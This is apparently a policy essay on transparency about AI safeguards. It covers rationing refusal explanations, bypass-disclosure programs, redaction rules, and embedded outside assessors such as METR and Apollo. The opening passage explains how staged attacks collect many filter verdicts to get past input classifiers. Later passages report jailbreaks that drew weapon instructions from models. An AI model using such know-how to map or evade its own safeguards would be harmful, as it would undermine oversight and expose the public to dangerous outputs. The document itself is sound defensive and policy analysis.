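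A service could ration explanations, since attackers need far more of them than users do. The staged attack in *STACK* ran 20 searches of 1,024 rounds each to get past the input filter, and each round needed verdicts on 16 requests. That is more than 300,000 verdicts for that one layer. If a service explained three refusals per account per day and then switched to a uniform message, an attacker with one account would need more than 270 years to collect 300,000 explanations. An attacker with thousands of accounts would need much less time, so the service would also have to watch for linked accounts.

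The explanation can name the policy, such as a restriction on work with dangerous viruses, without naming the component that enforced it. This gives less protection if each filter enforces a different policy, because the policy then identifies the filter.

Another option is to let users appeal blocked requests to a human reviewer. If a service wrongly blocks 10,000 requests a day and users appeal 2% of them, reviewers would get 200 of these appeals a day. An attacker could appeal too, but each appeal would show a suspicious request to a reviewer.

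### Reporting a bypass

Someone who finds a way past a filter needs a safe way to tell the developer. In a September 2025 post, *From bugs to bypasses*, Kate S of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Robert Kirk of the AI Security Institute considered how well the methods for reporting software flaws would work for this. According to Professional Security, the post covers two kinds of program, bypass bounties and bypass disclosure programs. A bounty program pays for findings, while a disclosure program only has to provide a way to report them.

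Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarizes the NCSC's advice on programs for reporting bypasses. A developer should define what counts as a bypass, deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Sorting the reports can take a lot of work, and having a program does not in itself make a model safer. The NCSC left open how public these programs should be and how companies should cooperate on an attack that works against several of their models.

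Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programs for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers had to gain admission, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept a grade based on criteria the company did not share. Anthropic's terms barred participants from disclosing any bypass without its consent, even one it had already fixed. OpenAI's confidentiality terms covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

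Programs at other companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, excluded jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then called xAI) about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's newer program for reporting jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and warn other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure over Fable 5's abilities rather than to the relative severity of the risks.

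There may be a better reason for some of the difference. Defenders can repair software after a cyberattack method leaks, but nobody can recall instructions for a biological weapon. Jailbreak fixes are also often narrow, so a published prompt could help attackers find variants that still work. These are good reasons to keep the prompts and the model's answers secret, even after a fix. They don't justify hiding that a bypass existed, how serious it was or how long the company took to respond.

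Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar division. Confidentiality agreements would cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could always warn governments and other affected companies. Developers would publish their grading criteria. Eventually an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, notify every affected company and publish statistics. Its model would be CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a stake, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, but their proposal would let outsiders compare companies without giving attackers the prompts.

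### Redacted reports and outside assessors

Two sets of rules govern what the largest developers publish about their safeguards, and both allow redactions. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories that build the most capable models give the EU's AI Office detailed safety reports. They also publish summaries where the public needs the information to assess or reduce serious risks, but may leave out details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

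California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Readers can then at least tell where information is missing.

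Outside assessors can check some of what the public can't see, but their value depends on what they may publish. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR had better terms in a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, where it could state whether redactions mattered. It reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

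On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

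The first major result of this access, published three weeks later, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not its filters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states its main conclusions freely but reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. Because the main reason for secrecy was competition, the redactions don't show whether publishing the evidence would have helped an attacker.

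METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which drew on a private version of that report, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public report would have had much less basis for that judgment.

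OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The pilots are short and have a set scope. Six Apollo staff have four months to examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

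Some safety researchers told NPR that this fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot and that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

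Apollo had negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Without that right, readers might take a report of no problems as evidence that none existed, when the assessors had been unable to look. In September, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what such assessors should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.
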